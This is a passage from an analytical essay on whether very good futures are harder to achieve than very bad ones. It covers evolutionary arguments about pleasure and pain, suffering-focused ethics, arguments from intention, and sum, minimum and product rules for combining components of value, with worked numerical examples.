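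In animals, pleasure and pain play the role of the points. An animal that found a way to feel wonderful without eating, mating or looking after its young would probably have left few descendants. Selection therefore favoured animals that did not get stuck in this way, and Christiano suggests that boredom and the dislike of meaningless pleasure are among the results. In the 2017 discussion of s-risks, a defender of symmetry gave the example of alcohol, saying that populations with access to it evolve greater resistance. Animals don't search for new ways to hurt themselves, so there was no comparable pressure to evolve defences against extreme pain. Torturing an animal is therefore easier than making it lastingly happy, which requires overcoming the defences that evolved against lasting pleasure.

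Christiano calls this a relatively optimistic view. The defences only had to be good enough to stop our ancestors, who had no laboratories and did not understand their own brains. He thinks evolution could have found a solution so general that no outcome could be as good as the worst outcomes are bad, but he considers this unlikely. He thinks good worlds are difficult but not impossible to create, and that some of the intuitions that make them look impossible may be out of date.

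Christiano's explanation is a problem for the conjunctive view because it may explain away the intuitions behind premise 2. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that replays one excellent experience forever. This seems to waste the future, but perhaps only because people descend from animals that got bored. Yudkowsky accepts that the desire for novelty evolved this way and still wants to keep it. The origin of a desire does not settle whether its object is worth having. Natural selection also produced the horror of pain, and people do not mind pain any less when they learn this. Christiano's explanation therefore supports the symmetric view mainly for people who, on reflection, would be glad to lose their capacity for boredom.

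### The reply from suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. Critics often object that this priority comes from the same evolutionary skew, and that its defenders would give it up if they knew what the best pleasures were like. Magnus Vinding responded to this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022).

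Vinding largely accepts that a single disaster harmed our ancestors more than a single success helped them. He is less sure that pleasure is the opposite of pain. Perhaps animals act to relieve cravings and needs, and pleasure is that relief. Suppose Ruth comes in hungry from the hills and enjoys her supper. On this view, her enjoyment is the hunger going away, and once her hunger, tiredness and worries are all gone, she cannot feel any better. Vinding cites followers of the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus who held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. The hedonic scale would then extend far below zero but not above it.

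As evidence, Vinding mentions people who have felt far more bliss than most, including a meditator who reports many such states and still denies that pleasure exists as something positive. Many others who have known great joy would say the opposite, so reports like these don't settle much. He argues more convincingly that humility should apply to suffering as well as pleasure. Most people have never felt the best possible pleasure or the worst possible suffering, and it isn't obvious which is further from their experience.

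He also argues that people may be biased towards symmetry. Evolution gave them a strong wish to go on living almost whatever happens to them, which makes them want to believe that the good in life can outweigh the bad. Disproportionately intense suffering may also persist without biological evolution. If it helped animals compete, it may also help digital minds compete, and their designers might then not want to remove it.

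But Vinding's main reply is moral. Even if the best pleasure and the worst suffering were equally intense, he says, it would not follow that the pleasure could make up for the suffering. He argues that someone in agony has a problem, while the absence of a happy person is a problem for nobody. If happiness could outweigh suffering, it could be right to torture some people to give others enough pleasure. Vinding finds this very hard to believe, and he complains that defenders of symmetry tend to call such cases unrealistic instead of defending what their view implies.

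Tomasik takes a similar position with a different thought experiment. He would not press a button that created one person in torment and two in bliss, with the torment and bliss matched as closely as possible. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that we should measure how bad an experience is by the scale of the person who has it, just as we shouldn't think mushrooms are bad for everyone because we dislike them ourselves. Tomasik replies that a person under torture may be willing to give up all future happiness to make it stop. He concedes that a person in sufficiently intense bliss might likewise accept endless suffering to prolong it. No neutral judge can decide between them, and he sides with the person under torture.

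So the disagreement depends on a value judgement that no fact about energy or neurons could settle. Shulman allows for this by distinguishing what pleasure and pain are like from how much weight to give them. Even if Vinding's moral reply succeeds, it doesn't support the conjunctive argument. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, that is true whether happiness is the only component of value or one of twenty.

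### What the symmetric view must hold about other goods

People who value friendship or freedom for its own sake will probably not regard a galaxy of hedonium as the best possible world, however efficiently it runs. The equality of H and D does not address their view without some claim about goods other than pleasure.

One such claim is that a simple world might satisfy complex values best. The alien with the consuming wish for orgasmium is an example. While he lacks the means to fulfil it, he might seem almost like a normal human to his neighbours. The essay that introduced him suggests that ordinary people may have more in common with him than they realise, because most human values do not seem to grow with the resources available. For example, Ruth wants a few close friends, and she would not want a billion even if she had the resources of a galaxy.

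Suppose that friendship, freedom and knowledge can together add at most 100 units of value, while happiness adds one unit for every star, and there are a million stars. A universe containing only happiness would miss just 100 of a possible 1,000,100 units, or about 0.01%. The essay leaves open whether human values are like this. It also points out that the calculation assumes values add up, and that leaving out a good that multiplies the value of happiness would lose a larger share of the total.

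The symmetric view also requires that happiness keep adding value at the same rate as suffering subtracts it. If people cared less and less about each additional happy life but minded the millionth victim as much as the first, the simple paradise would be far less good than the matching hell would be bad.

Another claim is that designers could supply the other goods along with the pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that designers could recreate these in a more efficient form. For theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, they imagine a mind whose wish is already fulfilled because it wants there to be at least fourteen stars. But people may not care about such minds, however few resources they require. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that satisfying minds with true information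 about the outside world requires arranging the world as they wish, and thought that any wishes humans would care about call for a highly ordered world. The wish about fourteen stars avoids this difficulty only because hardly anyone would consider its fulfilment a great good.

In the 2017 discussion, the defender of symmetry also asked for equal treatment of pleasure and pain. Some people dismiss engineered pleasure because they see it as only a signal, one that no longer indicates the goods it used to. Pain is also a signal, but almost nobody thinks Ruth's agony would not matter if she had no blocked ureter and nothing else was wrong with her. So pain matters in itself, and consistency seems to require saying the same of pleasure.

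Most pluralists can agree with this, but they doubt that more pleasure can make up for the absence of the other goods. To answer them, a defender of symmetry has to hold that having a real friend is worth some finite amount of extra enjoyment to Ruth, and that with enough enjoyment the weekend with the paid companion would be better.

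## The case that people aim at good futures and seldom at bad ones

A third reply to the conjunctive argument is that a small target is not hard to hit for people who are aiming at it. Ruth, for example, easily opens the four-digit lock on her cottage because she knows the code and does not have to guess. People who give this reply can grant that very good worlds are a tiny share of the possible ones, and they need not claim that pleasure alone could make a world wonderful.

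*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses powered flight as its example. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a heavier-than-air machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers worked towards that result. Flight has also evolved more than once through natural selection, without a designer, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings. The essay is part of *Better Futures* (2025), a series by the philosopher William MacAskill.

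Aiming for a good outcome can greatly raise the chance that all its components go well. If chance alone decides, all four of Ruth's value components go very well on one weekend in 10,000. If planning raises the chance for each component from 10% to 90%, and the four are still independent, all of them go very well on 0.9^4, or about 66%, of weekends. A longer list is harder to satisfy even with planning this good, and twenty independent components at 90% each would all go very well on only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of weekends.

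MacAskill accepts the reply only in part, and still expects humanity to miss most of the value it could achieve. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the Forethought essay led him to raise that estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer analysis he lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

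### Why people seldom aim at bad things

Engineers also build bombs, so the reply needs a reason to think that people will seldom use the same skill to make the world terrible. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that people sometimes bring about good things because those things are good, but rarely bring about bad things because they are bad. Ruth's friend cooks supper partly because it will please her. The farmer whose tractor wakes her at five wants to get the hay in, not to spoil her morning. If technology makes people better able to get what they want, more of the world should come to consist of things that somebody wanted for their own sake, and few of those things are bad.

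Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, had already reached a similar conclusion. He described two ways the future could go well. People who want the best for themselves might bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, or altruists might use their influence to create one. He put more weight on the altruists, because self-interest gives people little reason to create large happy populations or to make sure that new kinds of mind enjoy their lives. He suspected that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

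For example, suppose that resources do a thousand times as much good when altruists control them as when anyone else does. Altruists with 1% of the resources then create 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of value, while everyone else creates 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the altruists account for about 91% of the total. This result depends on the factor of a thousand, which is invented.

Christiano also expected altruists to gain influence over time, because people who care about the distant future save more and plan further ahead. Forethought grants that patient people may gain influence, but they need not be altruists. They may want to build more and more shrines to themselves, or serve a misguided ideology. And if people make the most important decisions soon, patient people will not have had time to gain that influence.

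Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare the preferences of whoever will shape the future with those that people today would hold after ideal reflection. They call the two sets parallel if they agree, anti-parallel if one is the exact reverse of the other, and orthogonal if one side wants things that the other regards as neutral, such as paperclips. Future agents who care about moral reflection will have more time for it and better science to inform it, which should bring their preferences closer to parallel. If preferences drift instead, they are much more likely to end up orthogonal than anti-parallel, because there are so many possible preferences. On average, then, the future should fall somewhere between parallel and orthogonal, and so be better than neutral.

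This is less reassuring for anyone who accepts the conjunctive view. If one great evil is enough to make a world terrible, preferences only have to favour that evil, or something that leads to it, to produce such a world, even if they are not the exact reverse of human ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge the second danger when they warn that orthogonal preferences could have devastating side-effects.

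### Whether people will aim at the same good

People agree much less about what counts as a very good future than engineers do about what counts as flying, and Forethought doubts that they will ever agree. Most people with power would aim at the right target only if they reached an accurate view of what makes the future good and wanted to bring about whatever that view recommends. Most altruism is not like this. If Ruth gives money to a donkey sanctuary because she loves donkeys, and would keep giving after learning that another charity did far more good, she is aiming at the welfare of donkeys rather than at the good as such.

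People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. With enough technology, a hedonist might turn life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences would think a poor result. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are bound to be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

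Past moral progress is also not a reliable sign of more to come. Many groups won better treatment because their members protested, went on strike and argued for it. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do any of this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves, but the evidence so far is weak. Forethought estimates the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

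Forethought's main argument against expecting people to agree applies whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth about what is best may seem so alien to most people that they don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same views. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

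All these doubts are about how much of the best possible value people will achieve, and they give little reason to expect worlds far below the zero point. Two groups may each think the other's utopia wastes most of the universe and still prefer it to an empty universe. As with the fragility of value, it takes a further argument to show that a future that falls far short of the best would also be very bad.

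Forethought puts more hope in trade than in agreement. A multimillionaire who wanted every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's head on it could acquire most of them while owning a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. People with different moral views might trade in the same way. If most people wanted a pleasant common-sense utopia and a small group wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Each side would get nearly everything it valued. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might also agree to create beings who have plenty of both.

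The gains from trade shrink when both sides always want more resources and have exacting ideas about how to use them. If two groups want to devote the galaxies to worship but disagree about which god to worship, neither has much to offer the other. Trade also doesn't help a moral view that nobody with power holds, so it is less promising if only a few people end up in control.

Forethought considers whether a good future could come about without anyone aiming at it, much as humanity became far richer even though most people pursued wealth only for themselves and those close to them. It finds the connection between self-interest and overall value too loose. Self-interested people have no reason to create additional happy lives that do not benefit them, and may create miserable ones that do. Flight evolved without anyone aiming at it, but it is also a weak precedent. Wings helped animals reproduce,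 and it is unclear whether what makes a world good would help anything spread in the same way.

### People who do intend harm

Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Suppose one person cares a great deal about animals and another does not care about them at all. The second can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless the first hands over resources. The person making the threat need not enjoy the animals' suffering or think it good, but has an incentive to make the threatened outcome as terrible as possible in the victim's eyes. So even if MacAskill is right that people rarely seek bad things as ends, they could still create very bad things on purpose as a means.

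Forethought calls threats an important problem that it has not studied closely. It says little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. If bad things weigh more heavily than good things, carrying out threats with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future. The problem is worst under a moral view that limits how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. A rich civilisation would soon reach that limit, and every threat carried out afterwards would lower the total. A legal system might prevent such threats, but Forethought is not sure that every side would accept it or that it would last.

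Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some people have sadistic, hateful or vengeful preferences. They reply that the large majority of people's preferences about others seem positive, though this is hard to quantify. Even a small share of malicious preferences matters, because malice can be as effective as altruism. Suppose that, in the example with the altruists, sadists control 0.1% of the resources and do as much harm with each unit as the altruists do good. They subtract 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit from a total of about 11. The future is still good, but sadists with a tenth of the altruists' resources have done slightly more harm than the entire self-interested majority has done good.

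Retribution is an especially hard case for the argument that people aim at good futures and seldom at bad ones. Someone who wants the wicked to suffer may think their suffering is just, and so seek it as something good. Moore thought that adding pain to wickedness could make the whole less bad if the pain was a punishment, and some religious believers have regarded endless punishment as just. The argument is therefore reassuring only if the things people think are good really are good.

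### Harm as a by-product

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agree almost entirely with MacAskill that people sometimes benefit others as an end and rarely harm others as an end. But they argue that because it is easier to harm than to benefit, accidental effects and the side-effects of what people do for themselves and those close to them are likely to be harmful. On the drive to the cottage, Ruth could kill a cyclist through a moment's carelessness, but she would have to be extraordinarily lucky to save someone's life by accident.

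Factory farming is the clearest large-scale example of harm without ill will. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people developed its technologies because they wanted to eat meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. They estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. According to Forethought, there were no such farms in 1900, and by 2025 they accounted for the slaughter of over 70 billion land animals. Natural selection is an even purer example, since it has no intentions.

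*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* also starts from an absence of malice, and concludes that the future should contain less suffering than the present. It argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so they allow suffering only where it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering, and technology should bring people closer to those solutions. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology should reduce the effort required.

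The weak step is the one about efficiency. Over the past century, more efficient ways of producing meat have involved more suffering. The trend could reverse, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think plant-based and laboratory-grown meat will probably become more efficient than raising animals. They also note that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years. We don't know whether suffering would save effort for the builders of digital minds, and the answer could differ by kind of work.

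A better answer, from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is that deliberate effects could outweigh side-effects. Future agents may use vast numbers of powerless minds as tools, such as robots or characters in simulations. Nobody knows whether such minds would be happy or unhappy by default, but they would be made to do a job, not to feel as much as possible, so minds that altruists design for happiness should produce far more of it per unit of resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect altruists to put many more resources into such minds than sadists put into minds designed to suffer. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that judge the world by the welfare of those in it, though not on an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to avoiding the bad.

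Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied that preventing extinction could have negative expected value, and recommended Anthony DiGiovanni's earlier critique of the same article. The complexity of value is one reason to share their doubts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 units of energy, 900 go to tools that produce one unit of suffering per unit of energy, and ten go to minds designed for happiness that produce 200 units of happiness per unit of energy. A hedonist counts 2,000 units of good against 900 of bad. Someone who thinks that a good life also needs real friends, freedom and variety may get only 20 units of value per unit of energy, because such lives are harder to provide, and so counts 200 units of good against the same 900 of bad. These figures are also invented, but they show how a conjunctive view of the good weakens the argument from intention, because the good that people aim at takes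 more energy to produce while the suffering they cause by accident is as bad as before.

Good intentions do help against accidents, because people can look for dangers and remove them. Twenty independent routes to a terrible future, each with a 2% chance, gave a probability of about 33%. If people cut each chance to 0.2%, the probability falls to about 4%. But they can only do this for dangers they know about. If five of the twenty remain undiscovered and stay at 2% each, the probability is about 12%, and most of it comes from those five. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites such unknown dangers as one reason not to be very confident that the future will be good.

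Engineers also learned to build safe aircraft from earlier crashes. Humanity may get fewer attempts at settling the galaxy, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether it could stop in time. If people survive, their wiser descendants might discover that settling space would be a mistake and decide against it, an option that extinction would remove. But descendants wise and unselfish enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. Indifferent or malicious descendants, who would do the most harm, are the least likely to hold back. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of keeping this option at just 0.07.

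### Average futures and typical futures

Someone can believe that the future is good in expectation and also that it will probably be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk comes close to this position. It expects more happiness than suffering overall but has doubts about the median future, the one in the middle when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. In a lottery of 100 equally likely futures, five tickets might be worth 1,000 units each, 35 worth 1 unit, and 60 worth −10. The good tickets add up to 5,035 units and the bad ones to −600, so the average ticket is worth about 44. But the median ticket is worth −10, and a single draw has a 60% chance of being a bad future.

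The argument from intention mainly concerns the five best tickets, which stand for futures where people aim at something very good and achieve it. These tickets raise the average without making a good future likely. MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% is also an average. For example, a 7% chance of the best possible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one would give an average in that range.

Whether this lottery is worth playing depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. It offers about 8.4 units of good for every unit of bad, so it is worth playing for people who would accept five to one but not for those who insist on ten to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have put the real ratio of good to bad at 1,000,000 to 1. It considers this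 far too high, because people tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes they hope for and avoid thinking about horrors, and because such an extreme ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence.

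## How the components of value combine: sums, products and minimums

Evaluating a lottery over futures requires a single score for each future. For a hedonist, that score is pleasure minus pain, but anyone who values happiness, freedom and friendship separately needs a rule for combining their scores. The conjunctive argument depends on which rule is used. Premise 2 is that a very good world must score high on every component, and premise 3 is that one very low score makes an otherwise blank world strongly negative. Both premises are true under some rules, but at least one is false under several natural ones.

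### The same worlds under different rules

The table compares six worlds under four rules for combining the scores of ten value components. Each component is scored from −1, as bad as it can be, to +1, as good as it can be. Three of the rules take the sum, the minimum and the product of the scores. The mixed rule, in the last column, multiplies the scores, counting any negative score as 0, and then adds the negative scores to the result.

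| Scores on the ten components | Sum | Minimum | Product | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at +1 | +10 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Nine at +1, one at 0 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at +1, one at −1 | +8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eight at +1, two at −1 | +6 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| One at −1, nine at 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| All at −1 | −10 | −1 | +1 | −10 |

A +1 in one column need not be as good as a +1 in another, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

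If value is the sum of its components, premise 2 is false. Nine successes and a blank total +9, which is 90% of the best possible score, and even nine successes and a disaster total +8. In an otherwise blank world, agony scores −1 and joy scores +1. All ten components must go as badly as possible to reach −10, just as all ten must go as well as possible to reach +10. If the components are independent and each is as likely to go well as badly, very good and very bad totals are equally likely, however many components there are.

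Someone who adds up the components of value can still be a pessimist if they think some components can fall further below zero than any can rise above it. If there are ten components, and pain can go down to −1,000 while nothing goes above +1, agony alone is a hundred times as bad as the best possible world is good. This asymmetry comes from how bad pain is, not from how many values there are. For a hedonist, whose only scale would run from −1,000 to +1, the ratio would be a thousand.

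Taking the minimum makes both premises true, and it can make low values far more likely than high ones. If the ten scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, the chance that all of them exceed +0.5 is 0.25^10, about one in a million. The chance that at least one falls below −0.5 is 1 − 0.75^10, about 94%.

However, the minimum is hard to accept as a view about what matters. On the night of the kidney stone, Ruth's friend might sit up with her, make tea and drive her to hospital at dawn. Under the minimum, none of this makes the weekend better as long as the pain stays at −1. The minimum also implies that ten equally bad disasters at once are no worse than one.

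The product works sensibly if scores run only from 0 to 1. A failed component then reduces the whole to 0 but never lower, which is the fragility thesis in arithmetical form. Negative scores cause two problems. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a world with eight components at +1 and two at −1 scores the same as a perfect world. And any component at 0 makes the whole product 0, so a world that contains agony but is otherwise blank scores no worse than an empty one. Premise 3 describes exactly this kind of world.

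Multiplying by a negative score makes sense when only one factor can be negative. Total utilitarians, for example, multiply the number of lives by their average welfare, and the number of lives cannot be negative. A world of 10^20 miserable people is then very bad, but it takes both misery and a huge population to make it so. A very good world likewise needs both happiness and a huge population, so under this rule very bad outcomes are as conjunctive as very good ones.

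The mixed rule fits the conjunctive view best. One great evil is enough to make a world strongly negative, further evils make it worse, and one missing good reduces the value of a nearly perfect world to zero. The rule is also close to Moore's view that what accompanies a pleasure affects its value much more than what accompanies a pain affects its badness. Its weakness shows in the third row of the table, where nine successes and a disaster score no better than the disaster alone. This implies that someone with a loving family, absorbing work and a terrible illness would be no better off than someone with just the illness. A gentler version could let a failed component remove most of the good instead of all of it, but the less it removes, the less a very good world needs every component.

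### The product model in *No Easy Eutopia*

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) multiplies the components of value to argue that most futures would fall far short of the best that humanity could achieve, even if humanity survived and had plenty of everything. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Such a world could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants do not notice. It might treat vast numbers of digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or be much smaller than it could have been. A future of happy, free clones would lack diversity, and one of happy, very diverse engineered drones would lack autonomy.

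In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th centile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th centile, which they treat as the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48.

Each factor averages 1/2, and when factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. With five factors, the average future is therefore worth (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 0.031. With ten, it is worth about 0.001, although the average score on each factor is still 1/2.

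Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one, which here means a product above 0.24. To find how often this happens, take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The negative natural logarithm of a factor drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The total for five factors therefore behaves like the wait for the fifth such event. The product exceeds a threshold c when this wait is shorter than L = −ln c minutes, and the chance of that is

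P(product > c) = 1 − c × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24)

For c = 0.24, L is about 1.427 and the bracket is about 4.10. The chance is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or roughly 1.5%. The same formula puts the median future at about 0.009, so a typical future in this model has less than 2% of the value of the best feasible one. Elsewhere, the essay defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile. That future has a value of about 0.64 in this model, and by that standard only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

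When factors are multiplied, high scores on most of them do not help much if one is low. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Increasing the third factor to 1 would raise the product to about 0.71.

Futures in this model can lose value, but they are all better than extinction. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, and a product of positive numbers is always positive. Moorhouse and MacAskill also list religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist views on which today's world is a moral catastrophe, but explain that they do not mean that any of these views rates the world as worse than extinction. Their model supports premise 2 but neither supports nor undermines premise 3.

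However, some of the flaws Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss could make a future's value negative. On critical-level views, a life adds value if its welfare is above some positive level and subtracts value if its welfare is below that level. A short life has less room for welfare, so a future full of happy but very short-lived minds might be worse than nothing on such a view. They also suggest that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. The lower limit of 0 on the model's factors is therefore a modelling choice.

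Changing that choice would not necessarily make terrible futures easier to reach than wonderful ones. If happiness ran from −1 to +1 while the other four factors still ran from 0 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction. But terrible futures would be exactly as rare as wonderful ones, because a terrible future would also need high scores on the other four factors.

#### Evidence for a product

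Moorhouse and MacAskill support the product partly by analogy with individual lives. Someone who has good relationships, material comfort and everything else that predicts well-being, but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, may be much closer to the median life than to the best lives. Wealth seems to work similarly. It is roughly lognormally distributed, as one would expect if it were the product of many separate influences, and people who do well on every influence end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most.

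Neither comparison is much evidence about the combination rule, because in both cases one bad component causes others to fall. Chronic pain makes it harder to work, sleep, travel and see friends. Ruth's kidney stone stops her enjoying the hills and her friend's company. Someone who added up the components would agree that her weekend was ruined, since nearly all of them had fallen. To test whether one bad component takes away the *value* of the others, we would have to imagine the others staying as high as before, which is difficult with severe pain. The survey of hospital patients has the same problem. Most of them rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, but that condition also makes many other parts of a good life harder to have.

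Multiplying the factors also has a consequence that few people would accept at first. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best one and a 50% chance of extinction. By this measure, the future with a single factor at 0.03 is as good as a 3% chance of the same future with that factor raised to 1 and a 97% chance of extinction. If the weak factor is diversity, this means accepting near-certain extinction for a small chance of more varied lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their view does not seem intuitively obvious, given how they measure value. They add that someone could think a gamble better and still think it wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf. That explains a reluctance to take the gamble, but many people would also deny that the gamble is as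 good as the certain future.

### Independence and correlation

How often everything goes well also depends on how correlated the components are. Suppose each of ten components has a probability of 0.8 of going well, 0.05 of going very badly, and 0.15 of ending near zero. If they are independent, all ten go well in 0.8^10, or 11%, of cases, and at least one goes very badly in 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten always share the same outcome, the figures are 80% and 5%. With the same probabilities for each component, at least one going very badly is therefore nearly four times as likely as all ten going well under independence, but one-sixteenth as likely under perfect correlation.

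The table also shows how this affects average value if going well counts as +1, going very badly as −1, and anything else as 0.

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All ten go well | 11% | 80% |
| At least one goes very badly | 40% | 5% |
| Average value under the sum | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Average value under the minimum | −0.29 | +0.75 |

Under the minimum, correlation turns a future that is bad on average into a good one. Under the sum, correlation doesn't affect the average, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, but it does change the spread. With independent components, the chance that the sum falls below zero is less than one in a thousand, since a few disasters nearly always come with many successes. With perfect correlation, there is a 5% chance that the sum is −10. So people who accept the minimum should hope for correlation, while those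 who add the components should hope for independence if they are most afraid of the very worst worlds.

The truth presumably lies between these extremes. If a common cause sometimes settles all ten components together, and they are otherwise independent, complete success is more likely than any disaster when the common cause operates in more than about 28% of cases. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires mostly independent components as well as a conjunctive rule.

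Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* applies the same reasoning to the product model. Five independent factors have an average product of 1/32. If the factors are perfectly correlated, the product is a single random number raised to the fifth power, which averages 1/6, more than five times as much. The chance of a product above 0.24 rises even more, from about 1.5% to about 25%, because only that one number has to exceed 0.75.

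Shared decision-makers could link the components. Forethought argues that many of the choices that matter will fall to the same governments and AI companies, so the quality of their judgement could affect nearly every component. On the product model, it can be better for one decision-maker to settle everything, even one who would do somewhat worse on each component on average, because a chance of getting everything right is worth more than a near-guarantee of getting some things right and others wrong. Forethought treats this as a reason to want responsible people in charge, but warns against trying to seize power oneself, since people are poor judges of how well they would use it. *How to Make the Future Better* calls the record of centralised power terrible and recommends handling the argument with care.

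The argument for a single decision-maker also depends on the assumption that value cannot fall below zero. In the product model, a ruler who gets five things wrong does little more harm than one who gets a single thing completely wrong, because the future is worth almost nothing either way. If great evils add up, a ruler who gets everything wrong does far more harm than one who gets a single thing wrong.

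Better ways to make collective decisions could link the components without concentrating power. Forethought suggests better voting methods and AI advisers that help people notice and avoid subtle mistakes. A powerful AI's values could also be a common cause of the components, though a weaker one if, as *complexity of value* suggests, the good has no common core.

Components can also compete. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a society might become so anxious to avoid moral errors that it stifled freedom. They also mention a future of nearly identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible for the person living it. This would increase happiness but reduce variety. Competition makes complete success less likely than it would be if the components were independent. In the example with ten components, each has a one in five chance of not going well. If these failures tended to happen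 in different futures, every future could contain at least one, and the chance of complete success would be zero. The chance of at least one disaster could also rise, from 40% to at most 50%.

### Finding a rule through lotteries

Decision analysts have studied combination rules to help with decisions such as where to build an airport or a power station. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) covers the subject at book length, and *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) surveys the methods and their uses. An analyst asks a person about trade-offs and gambles, then works out which rule fits the answers, rather than assuming a sum or a product from the start.

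When there are at least three components, two conditions are enough to narrow the choice to two kinds of rule. Pick one component, say Ruth's enjoyment. The amount of enjoyment she would give up for more of any other component must not depend on the levels of the rest. Her attitude to gambles over enjoyment must not depend on the levels of the other components either. If both conditions hold, her preferences fit one of these two functions:

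Additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Multiplicative: 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here u is the overall value, and each uᵢ is a component's score, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The constant kᵢ is the overall value of having component i at its best and everything else at its worst. If these constants add up to 1, the function is additive. If they add up to less than 1, each component is worth more when the others are high, and economists call the components complements. If they add up to more than 1, each is worth less when the others are high, and the components are substitutes. The constants kᵢ determine the remaining constant, k, which is positive for complements and between −1 and 0 for substitutes.

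Suppose the only components are enjoyment (e) and friendship (f), and having both is worth 1 to Ruth. If either alone is worth 0.1, then u = 0.1e + 0.1f + 0.8ef, and most of the value comes from having both. If either alone is worth 0.9, then u = 0.9e + 0.9f − 0.8ef, and she loses little by missing one. If either alone is worth 0.5, the product term disappears and the values add up.

We can distinguish these cases by asking which of two coin tosses Ruth would prefer. In one, heads gives her an enjoyable weekend with her friend and tails gives her a dull one alone. In the other, heads gives her an enjoyable weekend alone and tails gives her a dull one with her friend. Both tosses give her a one in two chance of enjoyment and a one in two chance of company. If her values add up, she will not care which toss she gets. If they are complements, she should prefer the toss that gives her both or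 neither, which is worth 0.5 with the first set of numbers, compared with 0.1 for the other. If they are substitutes, she should prefer the toss that guarantees her exactly one, which is worth 0.9 with the second set.

The same test works for evils, where versions of the conjunctive view lead to different predictions. Under the mixed rule evils add up, so someone who follows it wants goods to occur together in one world but doesn't mind how evils are spread. Someone who follows the minimum would rather have all the evils in one world, because a second evil doesn't make an already ruined world worse.

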